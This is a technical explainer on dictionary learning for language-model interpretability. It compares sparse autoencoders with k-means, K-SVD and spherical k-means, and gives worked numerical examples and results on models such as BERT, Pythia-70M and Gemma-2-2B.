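# Dictionary learning objectives for finding discrete clusters in language model activations

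## Activations, dictionaries and clusters

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, a vector called an activation. Dictionary learning is a family of methods for describing many activations with a shared set of reference vectors, called a dictionary, using only a few entries for each activation. Most work on language models treats an entry as a direction that can be present in an activation to varying degrees. An older approach assigns similar activations to the same entry, which represents the group, so that the dictionary divides activations into discrete clusters. Both approaches are used in the hope that people can interpret the entries more easily than the raw numbers, which they cannot make sense of directly.

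Researchers often read activations from the residual stream, the running vector that a transformer carries along for each token. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output back to it. For example, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses the 4,096-coordinate vector at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta.

### Why single coordinates are hard to read

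An obvious way to study an activation is to examine one coordinate at a time. In some layers, the architecture treats each coordinate separately, for instance by applying a non-linear function to it. These coordinates are called neurons. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

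Individual coordinates of the residual stream are even less likely to be readable, because no nonlinear function acts on each one separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows for word embeddings that applying a random linear map to the vectors and its inverse to the weights that follow changes the coordinates entirely but leaves the model's outputs identical. Roughly the same argument applies to the residual stream.

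Superposition, the best-known explanation of polysemantic neurons, is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French. Each feature has its own direction, but the directions are not quite perpendicular, so an active feature also registers weakly as several others. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was rare, it represented more than two, despite the interference.

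Suppose that at most $k$ features are active at once, with values between −1 and 1, and that an error of $\epsilon$ in reading each feature is tolerable. If any two feature directions overlap by less than $\epsilon/k$, the other active features together change each reading by less than $\epsilon$. High-dimensional space has room for many directions that overlap this little. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to store $m$ features and read each with a single weighted sum. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also proved that linear reading needs dimensions roughly in proportion to $k^2$, while a non-linear method needs only about $k \log(m/k)$.

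The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the network predicts that token perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for the first two features, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at $\ln 2$, or about 0.7. So allowing only one active unit at a time, as a clustering does, doesn't guarantee that the units are readable. However, this calculation uses the loss on which language models train. Dictionaries usually train on squared error, which need not favour mixing features.

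### The linear representation hypothesis

Superposition builds on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents features as directions and that an activation is the sum of its active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's value. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all features, and the weak form covers only some. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples to the strong form, including the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformer language models but acknowledges that directions approximate some features well.

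The weak form, by contrast, cannot be refuted, Lee and colleagues argue, because a feature that fails the test may never have been one of the "some" it covers. They want every claim of linearity to name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. Their survey illustrates why the feature matters with a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which classify using one weighted sum of the activation, distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy.

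*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that semantic clusters and ordered circles, such as the one the months form, can both emerge when a network compresses and reconstructs one-dimensional features. Clusters and circles in a model therefore don't prove that its features are anything other than directions.

### The dictionary learning problem

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, write the general problem as

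$$\min_{D,\; z \ge 0} \;\; \sum_{x} \lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda R(z).$$

Here $x$ is an activation, a vector of $d$ numbers, and the sum runs over all the activations in the training set. The dictionary $D$ is a matrix with $d$ rows and $K$ columns. Each column is one entry, so $K$ is the dictionary size. Each activation has its own code $z$, which holds $K$ non-negative coefficients, one for each entry. $Dz$ is the sum of the entries weighted by these coefficients, and the first term is the reconstruction error, the squared length of $x - Dz$. $R(z)$ is the sparsity penalty, typically the sum of the coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets its weight against the reconstruction error. The length of the entries is capped because otherwise one could bring the penalty close to zero without changing the reconstruction, by lengthening the entries and shrinking the coefficients to match.

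$K$ is usually larger than $d$, so many different codes reproduce the same activation, and the penalty selects among them. The preference for sparse codes is based on a guess that a whole dataset may span many concepts while a single sentence contains few (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position*).

Two numbers describe how well a dictionary does on this problem. L0 is the number of active entries, meaning non-zero coefficients in $z$, usually averaged over activations. Explained variance compares the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ with the crude alternative of replacing every activation by the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

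$$1 - \frac{\sum_x \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\sum_x \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}.$$

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always predicts the mean. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) fitted three dictionaries to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Bhalla and colleagues reached about 85% on Llama-3.1-8B with 64 active entries out of 32,768. These figures can't be used to rank the dictionaries, because the models differ. Explaining more variance also doesn't guarantee that the entries are interpretable.

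Searching for the best code for each activation separately is slow. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a small neural network of one hidden layer, an encoder followed by a decoder:

$$z = g(W^{\top}x + b_e)$$

$$\hat{x} = Dz + b_d$$

$W$ is a second matrix of the same shape as $D$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constant offsets, and $g$ is a non-linear function. In the basic version, $g$ is the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Other choices of $g$ give the SAE variants now in use. Training adjusts $W$, $D$ and the offsets together to lower the sum of the reconstruction error and the penalty.

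Bricken and colleagues tried several classical search methods before choosing the SAE, which scaled to the 8 billion activations they wanted to use. They also worried that a stronger search might recover features that the language model itself could not access. The work of Garg and colleagues gives a separate reason for using an encoder matrix distinct from the decoder. The vector that best detects a feature can differ from the vector that represents it. The vector that detects "cat" needs to be nearly perpendicular to the vector that represents "happy", but the vectors that represent "cat" and "happy" can overlap considerably.

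### Entries as directions, entries as points

The general problem does not specify what a dictionary entry represents. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two interpretations by their constraints. If concepts are directions, every entry has length one and the coefficients can be any non-negative numbers, so the possible reconstructions form a cone that extends without limit from the origin. If concepts are points, the entries can lie anywhere but the coefficients must be non-negative and add up to one. Each reconstruction is then a weighted average of entries, and the possible reconstructions fill the entries' convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them. Sparsity restricts both sets by allowing only a few entries to contribute to each reconstruction.

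For example, suppose a dictionary has two entries, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the activation is (3, 3). Treating the entries as directions gives an exact reconstruction, with a coefficient of 3 on each. If the entries are points, they can only reconstruct activations on the line segment between them. The closest point on that segment is (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 12.5. Placing an entry closer to the activation would reduce this error.

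The difference between directions and points is clearest when only one dictionary entry is active. A direction can represent every point on a ray, so an activation and its double share an entry and differ only in their coefficients. An entry that is a point always has a coefficient of 1, so the reconstruction is the entry itself. Using points in this way gives k-means, the standard clustering algorithm, which assigns each activation to its nearest entry.

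### A French colour word

On the direction reading, the activation for the French word *rouge* is the sum of a part for the colour red, a part for the French language, and a remainder. It shares its colour part with *red* and its language part with *bleu*. One can test this reading by checking whether the difference between the activations for *rouge* and *red* equals the difference between those for *bleu* and *blue*.

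On the point reading, *rouge* belongs to a group of similar words. If the sum above is roughly right, *rouge* differs from *bleu* only in its colour part and from *red* only in its language part. A coarse clustering therefore puts *rouge* with the French colour words *bleu* and *vert* if the language parts are further apart than the colour parts, and with *red* and *rojo* if the colour parts are further apart.

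Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, illustrates the same contrast with coloured shapes, an example from the neuroscience literature. One code has a unit for every pairing, such as red circle or blue square, while another has separate units for colours and shapes, which combine. Olah notes that a linear probe for "red" succeeds even on the first code, which has no unit for red, because the probe can add up all the units for red things. Similarly, a probe that detects French does not show that the model has a French direction, because the probe would also succeed if the model had a collection of French clusters.

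Bhalla and colleagues prove that point entries cannot separate such a sum into its parts. Suppose the colour parts and the language parts occupy perpendicular subspaces, the language part always has a length of at least $\delta$, and the entries sit among the combined activations and cover them to within $\epsilon$. Then every entry is at least $\delta - \epsilon$ from every pure colour part. With $\delta = 5$ and $\epsilon = 1$, every entry is at least 4 from the pure colour part for "red". Each entry stands for a combination, and covering all the combinations takes more entries than covering the parts. Averaging entries does not help, because the midpoint between *rouge* and *azul* (Spanish for "blue") is a blend of two colours and two languages that in general matches no word.

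Evidence from real models supports a mixture of the two readings. Lee and colleagues list a study that found a direction for translation from English to French at the last layer of LLaMA-2 7B, and Templeton and colleagues found many entries that respond to one concept across several languages. Both results favour the sum. But Bhalla and colleagues collected about 900 activations for colours in Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts that gave a colour's hex code, and found that they lay on a curved, bowl-like surface, with hue running around it. A position on such a surface can't be described as an amount of a single direction. So *rouge* may well be a sum in which one part, the colour, is easier to describe by location. Both readings can also be accurate at once, because adding a few distinct colours to a few distinct languages produces separate clumps of activations.

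### Elman's nouns and verbs

The point reading is usually traced to Elman's *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), though *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988) had already reported cluster analyses of the same kind of network. Elman generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29 and trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict each next word. Each word's input vector had a 1 in the position assigned to that word and zeros elsewhere, so the inputs gave no information about which words were alike.

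After six passes through the text, Elman froze the weights, ran the text through once more and saved the hidden activations. He averaged them for each word and clustered the 29 averages hierarchically, which produced a tree with similar words on neighbouring branches. The tree split into verbs and nouns. The verbs split further by whether they take a direct object, and the nouns by whether they are animate. Elman concluded more generally that "representations that are near one another in the representational space form classes." When he replaced *man* throughout the text with a new word, *zog*, the new word took the place of *man* in the tree without further training.

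A footnote in the same paper includes a warning from Tony Plate about averaging activations. A hidden activation depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of one category follow similar words, so their average activations would be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman recommends checking for this by clustering the individual activations instead of the averages.

Plate objects to one step in the procedure, and a modern dictionary involves many more such steps. Five choices most affect which groups result. The similarity measure determines whether activations are compared by distance or by angle, and from what origin. The loss determines which errors count and how many entries may share an activation. Batching determines which activations contribute to each update of the entries. The dictionary size limits how finely the entries can divide the activations, and so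 whether *rouge* and *bleu* can have separate entries. The training schedule determines where the entries start, how fast they move and when they stop.

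## K-means as a dictionary with one active entry

K-means is the general dictionary problem with one active entry per activation and a coefficient fixed at 1. The sparsity penalty then has the same value for every activation and drops out. The cap on the length of the entries has to go too, because a coefficient stuck at 1 cannot stretch a short entry to reach a distant activation. What remains is

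$$\min_{D,\,c} \; \sum_{x} \lVert x - d_{c(x)} \rVert_2^2,$$

where $c(x)$ is the number of the entry that activation $x$ uses, and $d_{c(x)}$ is that entry. The unknowns are $K$ vectors and a division of the activations into $K$ clusters.

### Lloyd's algorithm

Trying every way to divide the activations into clusters is infeasible because the number of divisions grows exponentially with the number of activations. The standard method, Lloyd's algorithm, starts from $K$ guessed entries, then alternates between finding the optimal assignment of activations to the current entries and finding the optimal entries for that assignment.

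The assignment step holds the entries fixed and assigns each activation to the nearest one. Each activation contributes a separate term to the sum, so minimizing each term minimizes the sum for those entries.

The update step keeps the clusters still and moves each entry to its centroid, the mean of the cluster's members. For a cluster $C$ with $n$ members and centroid $m$, any candidate entry $d$ gives an error of

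$$\sum_{x \in C} \lVert x - d \rVert_2^2 \;=\; \sum_{x \in C} \lVert x - m \rVert_2^2 \;+\; n \lVert m - d \rVert_2^2.$$

The cross term is zero because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Only the last term depends on $d$, and it is zero when $d = m$. Moving an entry to the centroid therefore lowers the error by $n$ times the squared distance moved.

Neither step can raise the error, and a finite set of activations can be divided into clusters in only finitely many ways, so the algorithm eventually converges. Each entry then has a Voronoi cell, the region of points closer to that entry than to any other. The boundary between two neighbouring cells is flat and lies halfway between their entries.

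Suppose we run k-means with $K = 2$ on four activations, (4, 0), (2, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 1), starting with entries at (4, 0) and (0, 3). The assignment step pairs (2, 0) with the first entry and (0, 1) with the second, for a total squared error of 8. The update step moves the entries to (3, 0) and (0, 2), which halves the error to 4. Each activation is still assigned to its nearest entry, so the algorithm stops. The squared distances of the activations from their mean, (1.5, 1), add up to 17, so the final entries explain $1 - 4/17$, or 76%, of the variance.

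K-means can reach a worse solution if it starts from poorly chosen entries. If the entries begin at (4, 0) and (2, 0), the second is also assigned both points on the vertical axis and moves to about (0.67, 1.33). The point (2, 0) is still slightly closer to the moved entry than to (4, 0), so the algorithm stops with an error of about 7.3 and only 57% of the variance explained. People therefore usually run k-means from several different starts and keep the best result.

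### Clusters of BERT activations

Researchers were clustering the activations of language models well before SAEs became popular. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) took about 210,000 words of news text and grouped their activations in each layer of BERT into 1,000 clusters. They used hierarchical clustering with Ward's criterion, which starts with every activation in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the squared error. K-means minimises the same error, but Ward's method never undoes a merge. Annotators examined 279 clusters from the last layer and judged 243 of them (87.1%) meaningful. Some clusters captured fine distinctions, such as the one between decimal numbers used as percentages and those used for sums of money. The method is hard to scale because its memory use grows with the square of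 the number of activations, reaching about 400 GB for 200,000 of them.

K-means needs far less memory than hierarchical clustering. In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) used it to cluster 906,000 BERT activations in under 14 GB, while hierarchical clustering needed 450 GB for about a quarter of them. They had fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech, and they counted a cluster as aligned if at least 95% of its words belonged to one part of speech. With 600 clusters of the same 245,000 activations, 60.2% of the k-means clusters were aligned, against 47.8% of the hierarchical ones. The k-means share rose to 68.3% on the full set. These scores are inflated for both methods because BERT had just learned the labels used to judge the clusters. In Llama-2-7B, without such training, only 27.5% of clusters at layer 20 were aligned. But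 a cluster can fail this test and still make sense. Only 30% of the clusters that Dalvi and colleagues found in BERT's last layer matched a part of speech, far below the share that their annotators found meaningful. K-means has since become a routine baseline, for instance in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026), which also covers Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-3B.

### Letting the coefficient vary

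Now keep the limit of one active entry but let its coefficient be any non-negative number, so that the entries are directions of length one. The best coefficient for activation $x$ on entry $d$ is the projection $\langle x, d \rangle$, if that is positive, and the squared error is then

$$\lVert x \rVert_2^2 - \langle x, d \rangle^2.$$

The best entry for an activation is the one with the largest projection. This is the assignment rule of cosine k-means, which compares activations by angle. The update step also changes, setting each cluster's entry to the direction along which its members have the largest total squared projection, rather than to their mean. This direction is the first singular vector of the matrix whose columns are the members.

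In the four-point example, the entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) with coefficients 4, 2, 3 and 1 reconstruct every point exactly, so the dictionary explains 100% of the variance, compared with 76% for k-means. The clusters are the same in this example, but they can differ. Given the points (1, 0), (5, 0) and (4, 3) and two entries, k-means groups (5, 0) with (4, 3), because they are the closest pair. With free coefficients, (5, 0) is grouped with (1, 0), because both lie on the same ray from the origin. Free coefficients can never raise the lowest achievable error, because the ray through a centroid includes the centroid, but they can change which activations count as similar.

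A network that works this way is a top-1 SAE. It belongs to the family of TopK SAEs, in which the non-linear function keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero. The encoder's offsets give it some freedom over the shape of the regions. An activation's nearest centroid $\mu_i$ is also the one with the largest value of

$$\langle x, \mu_i \rangle - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_i \rVert_2^2,$$

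which is a weighted sum plus an offset, exactly what an SAE encoder computes. So a top-1 SAE can divide activation space just as k-means does. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, prove a more general version. The regions of a top-1 SAE always form a power diagram, a Voronoi diagram in which each entry may have a head start or a handicap, and suitable encoder weights and offsets can produce any such diagram. The difference from k-means then lies in the decoder, which can place reconstructions anywhere along a ray instead of at one point.

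An encoder that leaves out the offsets favours long centroids and can pick the wrong cluster. For example, with centroids at (3, 0) and (0, 2), the point (1, 1.2) is much closer to the second, but its inner product with the first is larger, at 3 against 2.4.

### Several active entries: K-SVD

K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein introduced in 2006, keeps Lloyd's alternation but lets each activation use up to $k$ entries. The Stanford AI Lab describes it as a generalisation of k-means that assigns each sample to several clusters at once. If we add a fifth point, (4, 3), to the four in the example, a dictionary with two active entries can reconstruct it as 4 times (1, 0) plus 3 times (0, 1), without a new entry.

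The assignment step is now much harder. With one active entry, a computer can simply try all $K$. With 20 active entries out of 4,096, there are about $7 \times 10^{53}$ combinations. K-SVD therefore settles for an approximation, such as matching pursuit, which builds the code greedily:

1. Start with the whole activation as the residual, the part still unexplained.
2. Find the entry that overlaps most with the residual.
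3. Use the overlap as that entry's coefficient and subtract the entry's contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat until $k$ entries are active.

The update step then changes the entries one at a time. For entry $j$, it takes the activations that use $j$ and subtracts the contributions of their other entries, leaving remainders for entry $j$ to approximate. The first singular vector of these remainders becomes the new entry, and the same calculation gives the new coefficients. Like moving an entry to the centroid in k-means, this step cannot raise the error, although the greedy assignment step can.

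Theory also favours a single active entry. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, use a known condition under which one can recover the correct entries of an activation that is an exact sum of $k$ of them:

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

The coherence $\mu$ is the largest overlap between any two unit-length entries. For $k = 1$, the condition holds unless two entries lie on the same line. For $k = 20$, it requires every overlap to be below 1/39. If the condition fails, recovery may still be possible but is no longer guaranteed.

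Older versions of K-SVD could not handle millions of activations in thousands of dimensions. Valentin and colleagues adapted it with two kinds of batching. Outer batching uses a fresh subset of the activations for each round of assignment and update. Inner batching updates many entries at the same time, one on each processor thread, and shares the results before the next group begins. This differs slightly from the original algorithm, in which each entry's update takes account of the one before, but they found that it barely harmed convergence. They also precomputed all the overlaps between entries, so that matching pursuit does not have to recalculate them for each activation.

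DB-KSVD (double-batch K-SVD) was tested on 2.6 million activations, each with 2,304 coordinates, from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight Google model. It learned 4,096 entries, with 20 active per activation, in about 8 minutes on a 128-thread machine without a GPU. The original K-SVD algorithm would have taken over 30 days, according to an estimate extrapolated from a smaller problem.

On SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, DB-KSVD with 4,096 entries beat the basic ReLU SAE on nearly every measure except automated interpretability, which measures how well a short written description of an entry captures when it is active. It was roughly level with newer SAEs on the other five measures. Valentin and colleagues suspect that the weakness in interpretability comes from near-duplicate entries, since the dictionary contained many pairs with an overlap close to 1. To discourage duplicates,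 they fitted the entries in groups, each trained on what the earlier groups left unexplained. This reduced the overlap between entries and improved interpretability, but slightly lowered scores on two other measures. With 16,384 entries, the change did not significantly improve interpretability.

A test on DINOv2, an image model, is more relevant to whether entries can be read as groups. DB-KSVD and the SAE both used matching pursuit to assign entries, so only the entries differed. DB-KSVD explained more variance in all six settings, but the SAE was better in all six at predicting an image's class from a single entry. In the larger model with 32 active entries, the SAE's accuracy was 93.2%, against 89.3% for DB-KSVD. K-SVD also allows negative coefficients, and about half of its coefficients were negative, against about 5% for the SAE. An entry used with both signs represents two opposite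 sets of activations, so it represents a single cluster poorly.

Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different training methods may have reached similar scores because both are close to the best possible score. That would be reassuring about SAEs, whose encoders are much cruder than matching pursuit. Similar scores could also mean that the tests are not sensitive enough to distinguish the dictionaries. Either way, the results weaken the practical objection to classical dictionary learning, which was that it could not handle enough data.

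### SAEs as a generalisation of k-means

*SplInterp* describes more exactly how SAEs relate to clustering. An SAE divides activation space into regions, each with a fixed set of active entries, so within a region the reconstruction is an affine function of the activation $x$ (a matrix times $x$, plus a constant). Budd and colleagues show that replacing this function with a constant vector in each region turns the SAE's reconstruction error into the k-means objective. In this sense, an SAE generalises a "k-means autoencoder", whose encoder picks a cluster and whose decoder returns its centroid.

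K-means has exactly $K$ regions, each with its own vector. A TopK SAE generalises this by activating $k$ of its $K$ entries at once, so it can have many more regions than entries, up to $\binom{K}{k}$, with one for each combination of active entries.

Budd and colleagues then ask what the best autoencoder would be if every region could have any affine function at all. For a given set of regions, they prove, the answer is to start from the region's mean and add a local principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which the members vary most:

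$$G(x) = \bar{x}_i + \sum_{\ell=1}^{K_i} \langle \xi_\ell^i,\; x - \bar{x}_i \rangle\, \xi_\ell^i \qquad \text{for } x \text{ in region } i.$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the mean of region $i$ and the vectors $\xi_\ell^i$ are its $K_i$ main directions of variation. A region includes a direction only if the variance along it exceeds the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, so $K_i$ depends on the local shape of the data. If $K_i = 0$ for every region, only the centroids remain. In the four-point example, one direction per cluster is enough to reconstruct the points exactly, as $(3, 0) \pm (1, 0)$ and $(0, 2) \pm (0, 1)$.

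An SAE cannot reconstruct more accurately than local PCA, because it has to build every region's function from one shared dictionary. Budd and colleagues argue that this sharing makes an SAE interpretable, since an entry is the same vector wherever it is active, whereas the first coefficient of local PCA in one region is unrelated to the first coefficient in another. In their test on 100 points in the plane, drawn from three clusters, TopK SAEs consistently had a lower error than k-means and a higher error than k-means with one local direction per cluster. The test is very small and measures only accuracy. The interpretability argument also assumes that a shared vector has the same meaning in every region, which the theorem does not establish.

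Budd and colleagues also applied alternating steps to SAE training. When the encoder is fixed, finding the best decoder is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. Their method alternates between taking gradient steps on the encoder, which move the regions, and solving for the decoder. It outperformed plain gradient descent when training data was scarce, both on images of handwritten digits and on Gemma-2-2B.

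### A k-means baseline for SAEs

If k-means is the simplest member of this family, its score shows how much of an SAE's reconstruction needs several active entries. Stefan Heimersheim (2025), an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, compared the two methods on Pythia-70M, a small open model whose residual stream has 512 coordinates. Heimersheim had considered SAEs' good reconstructions fairly solid evidence that activations are sums of sparse features, and wanted to know whether a method that doesn't assume such sums would do as well.

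The test used activations from layers 3 and 4 on ordinary web text, with 4,096 and 16,384 clusters to match the sizes of existing SAEs for the same model. Some runs removed the main directions of variation with PCA, then clustered what was left. The table gives Heimersheim's corrected figures for variance explained, from dictionaries fitted to a million activations. All dictionaries in a column have the same total number of entries, including PCA directions.

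| Method | Active entries | Layer 3, 4,096 | Layer 3, 16,384 | Layer 4, 4,096 | Layer 4, 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1 | 85.7% | 87.4% | 72.0% | 75.1% |
| 10 PCA directions, then clusters | 11 | 88.7% | 90.1% | 76.0% | 78.8% |
| 100 PCA directions, then clusters | 101 | 94.1% | 95.0% | 86.0% | 87.7% |

K-means explained 72–87% of the variance with one active entry. This was comparable to basic SAEs but below better ones, which often explain 90% or more with tens or hundreds of active entries. A top-1 variant did slightly better than plain k-means. Heimersheim built it by subtracting the mean activation, running k-means, rescaling the centroids to length one, and using the largest projection as the coefficient. Heimersheim expected an ideally trained top-1 SAE to match the k-means solution exactly, but this is only approximately right, because letting the coefficient vary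 can change which clusters fit best.

The first version of the result was more dramatic. It put k-means at up to 90%, a level that only SAEs with more than 100 active entries matched. A reader who could not reproduce this found the first of two errors. Heimersheim had forgotten to subtract the mean when calculating the total variance, which raised the scores by 3 to 8 percentage points. The second error mattered more. Heimersheim had computed the k-means scores with the standard formula for explained variance, but had taken the SAE scores from SAEBench, which computed a ratio for each activation separately and then averaged the ratios:

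$$1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}.$$

This version gives extra weight to activations near the mean, where a small error is a large fraction of the deviation. In the four-point example, every point has a squared error of 1, and k-means scores 76% by the standard formula but 61% by this one. The corrected comparison uses the standard formula for every method.

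A commenter repeated the test on GPT-2 with 3,072 centroids. K-means explained about 87% of the variance, and an SAE with 32 active entries explained about 95%. In an earlier attempt, an SAE with only four active entries had roughly matched k-means. The commenter warned that the code still needed checking, but the pattern is the same as on Pythia. One active entry explains most of the variance, and further entries reduce the remaining error. Going from 87% to 95% removes more than half of that error.

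K-means also achieves its score with a much shorter description of each activation. Identifying one of 16,384 clusters takes 14 bits, while identifying which 32 of 16,384 SAE entries are active takes about 330 bits, not counting their coefficients.

The natural control is to run k-means on random vectors. If it explains as much variance in them as in activations, its high score is little evidence that activations form clusters. Heimersheim tentatively reported 70–85% on random data but had not checked the code and told readers not to trust the number. For Gaussian vectors that vary equally in all 512 directions, information theory limits any set of 16,384 centroids to explaining less than 4% of the variance in new data. A score of 70–85% is therefore possible only if the random vectors varied mostly along a few directions or the code was wrong. The informative comparison would use random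 vectors with the same means and covariances as real activations, because these would have the same dominant directions but no clusters.

Heimersheim concluded that the corrected result is evidence neither for SAEs nor against them, which seems right. But it does mean that explaining 80% of the variance in these layers with an SAE is not enough to show that activations are sums of sparse features, because k-means can explain about as much without ever adding two entries together. The better SAEs do beat k-means, which could be because activations have several parts or because they have more detail than a few thousand points can capture. Heimersheim noted that the SAEs in the comparison may have been weak. One commenter also suspected that k-means does comparatively well on small models because their activations mostly reflect the current token, while an activation in a larger model may belong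 to many clusters at once.

A stricter test than explained variance would feed each reconstruction back into the language model and measure how much its predictions get worse. Heimersheim thought that SAEs might do much better than clusters on this test. To check for meaning, Heimersheim looked briefly at the text that most strongly matched some of the clusters and found related words and contexts, much as with good SAE entries.

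## Choosing the similarity measure: distance, angle and centring

K-means assigns each activation to the nearest entry, but there are several ways to measure which entry is nearest. Euclidean distance, $\lVert x - p \rVert_2$, is the length of the straight line between an activation $x$ and an entry $p$. The dot product, $\langle x, p \rangle$, multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths:

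$$\cos(x, p) = \frac{\langle x, p \rangle}{\lVert x \rVert_2 \, \lVert p \rVert_2}.$$

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Expanding the squared distance shows how the measures are related:

$$\lVert x - p \rVert_2^2 = \lVert x \rVert_2^2 - 2\langle x, p \rangle + \lVert p \rVert_2^2.$$

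If every vector has length one, the right-hand side is $2 - 2\langle x, p \rangle$ and the dot product equals the cosine, so all three measures rank the entries in the same order. In fact it is enough for the entries to have equal lengths, because $\lVert x \rVert_2$ is the same whichever entry we compare with $x$. When the entries differ in length, the measures can disagree completely. Take $x = (1, 1)$ and three entries:

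| Entry | Distance | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1.2, 0.6) | **0.45** | 1.8 | 0.95 |
| B = (5, 5) | 5.66 | 10 | **1.00** |
| C = (12, 0) | 11.05 | **12** | 0.71 |

A is closest to $x$ by distance, C has the largest dot product with $x$, and B has the highest cosine similarity. If we multiply $x$ by 5, the activation lies exactly at B, so B becomes the closest. The best matches by dot product and cosine similarity don't change.

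Distance makes sense if an activation's length carries meaning, and cosine if it doesn't. The activation's length doesn't affect how the dot product ranks entries, but the dot product favours long entries, so a top-1 SAE needs offsets to match k-means. Without them, an entry strictly inside the convex hull of the others never has the largest dot product with any activation, so it goes unused.

Cosine ignores only the overall scale of an activation. If the activation for *rouge* is the sum of a colour part (3, 0) and a language part (0, 3), doubling both parts leaves the angle unchanged. Doubling only the language part gives (3, 6), whose cosine with the original is 0.95. So even if every feature is a direction, the relative strengths of the features still affect the angle between two activations.

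### Spherical k-means

Spherical k-means is the version of k-means that clusters by angle. It first rescales every activation to length one, $\tilde{x} = x / \lVert x \rVert_2$, and then looks for $K$ entries, also of length one, that solve

$$\max_{\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K} \; \sum_x \max_i \, \langle \tilde{x}, \mu_i \rangle.$$

*GleanVec* (2024) gives the two alternating steps. The assignment step sends each activation to the entry with the highest cosine. The update step adds up the members of each cluster $C_i$ and rescales the sum to length one:

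$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_{x \in C_i} \tilde{x}}{\left\lVert \sum_{x \in C_i} \tilde{x} \right\rVert_2}.$$

To see why, let $r$ be the sum of a cluster's members. The cluster contributes $\langle r, \mu \rangle$ to the objective. If $\mu$ has length one, this equals $\lVert r \rVert_2$ times the cosine of the angle between $r$ and $\mu$, so it is largest when $\mu$ points along $r$. The plain mean also points along $r$, but it is shorter than one unless all the members coincide. For the members (1, 0) and (0, 1), the mean is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, and the correct entry is (0.71, 0.71). According to *Accelerating Spherical k-Means* (2021), rescaling the mean after each update is the only change the standard algorithm needs once the data have length one.

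*Inverted-File k-Means Clustering* (2020) points out that spherical and standard k-means do not always reach the same solution if the means keep their natural lengths instead of being rescaled. Suppose a cluster has $n$ members of length one and its mean has length $\bar{r}$, which is close to 1 for a tight cluster and close to 0 for a scattered one. Spherical k-means maximises the total of $n\bar{r}$ over the clusters. Standard k-means on the same vectors minimises the total of $n(1 - \bar{r}^2)$, which is equivalent to maximising the total of $n\bar{r}^2$. The two methods can also assign the same activation differently. If an activation of length one has a cosine of 0.5 with two centroids of lengths 0.9 and 0.5, the centroids tie under spherical k-means, but the squared distances are 0.91 and 0.75, so standard k-means assigns the activation to the more scattered cluster.

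Spherical k-means also differs from the one-active-entry dictionary with a free coefficient, although both assign activations by angle. That dictionary minimises squared error on the original activations, so long activations have more influence on its entries. For a cluster containing (10, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), its entry is almost exactly (1, 0), because the first vector has nearly all the squared length. Spherical k-means weights the two vectors equally and gives (0.89, 0.45).

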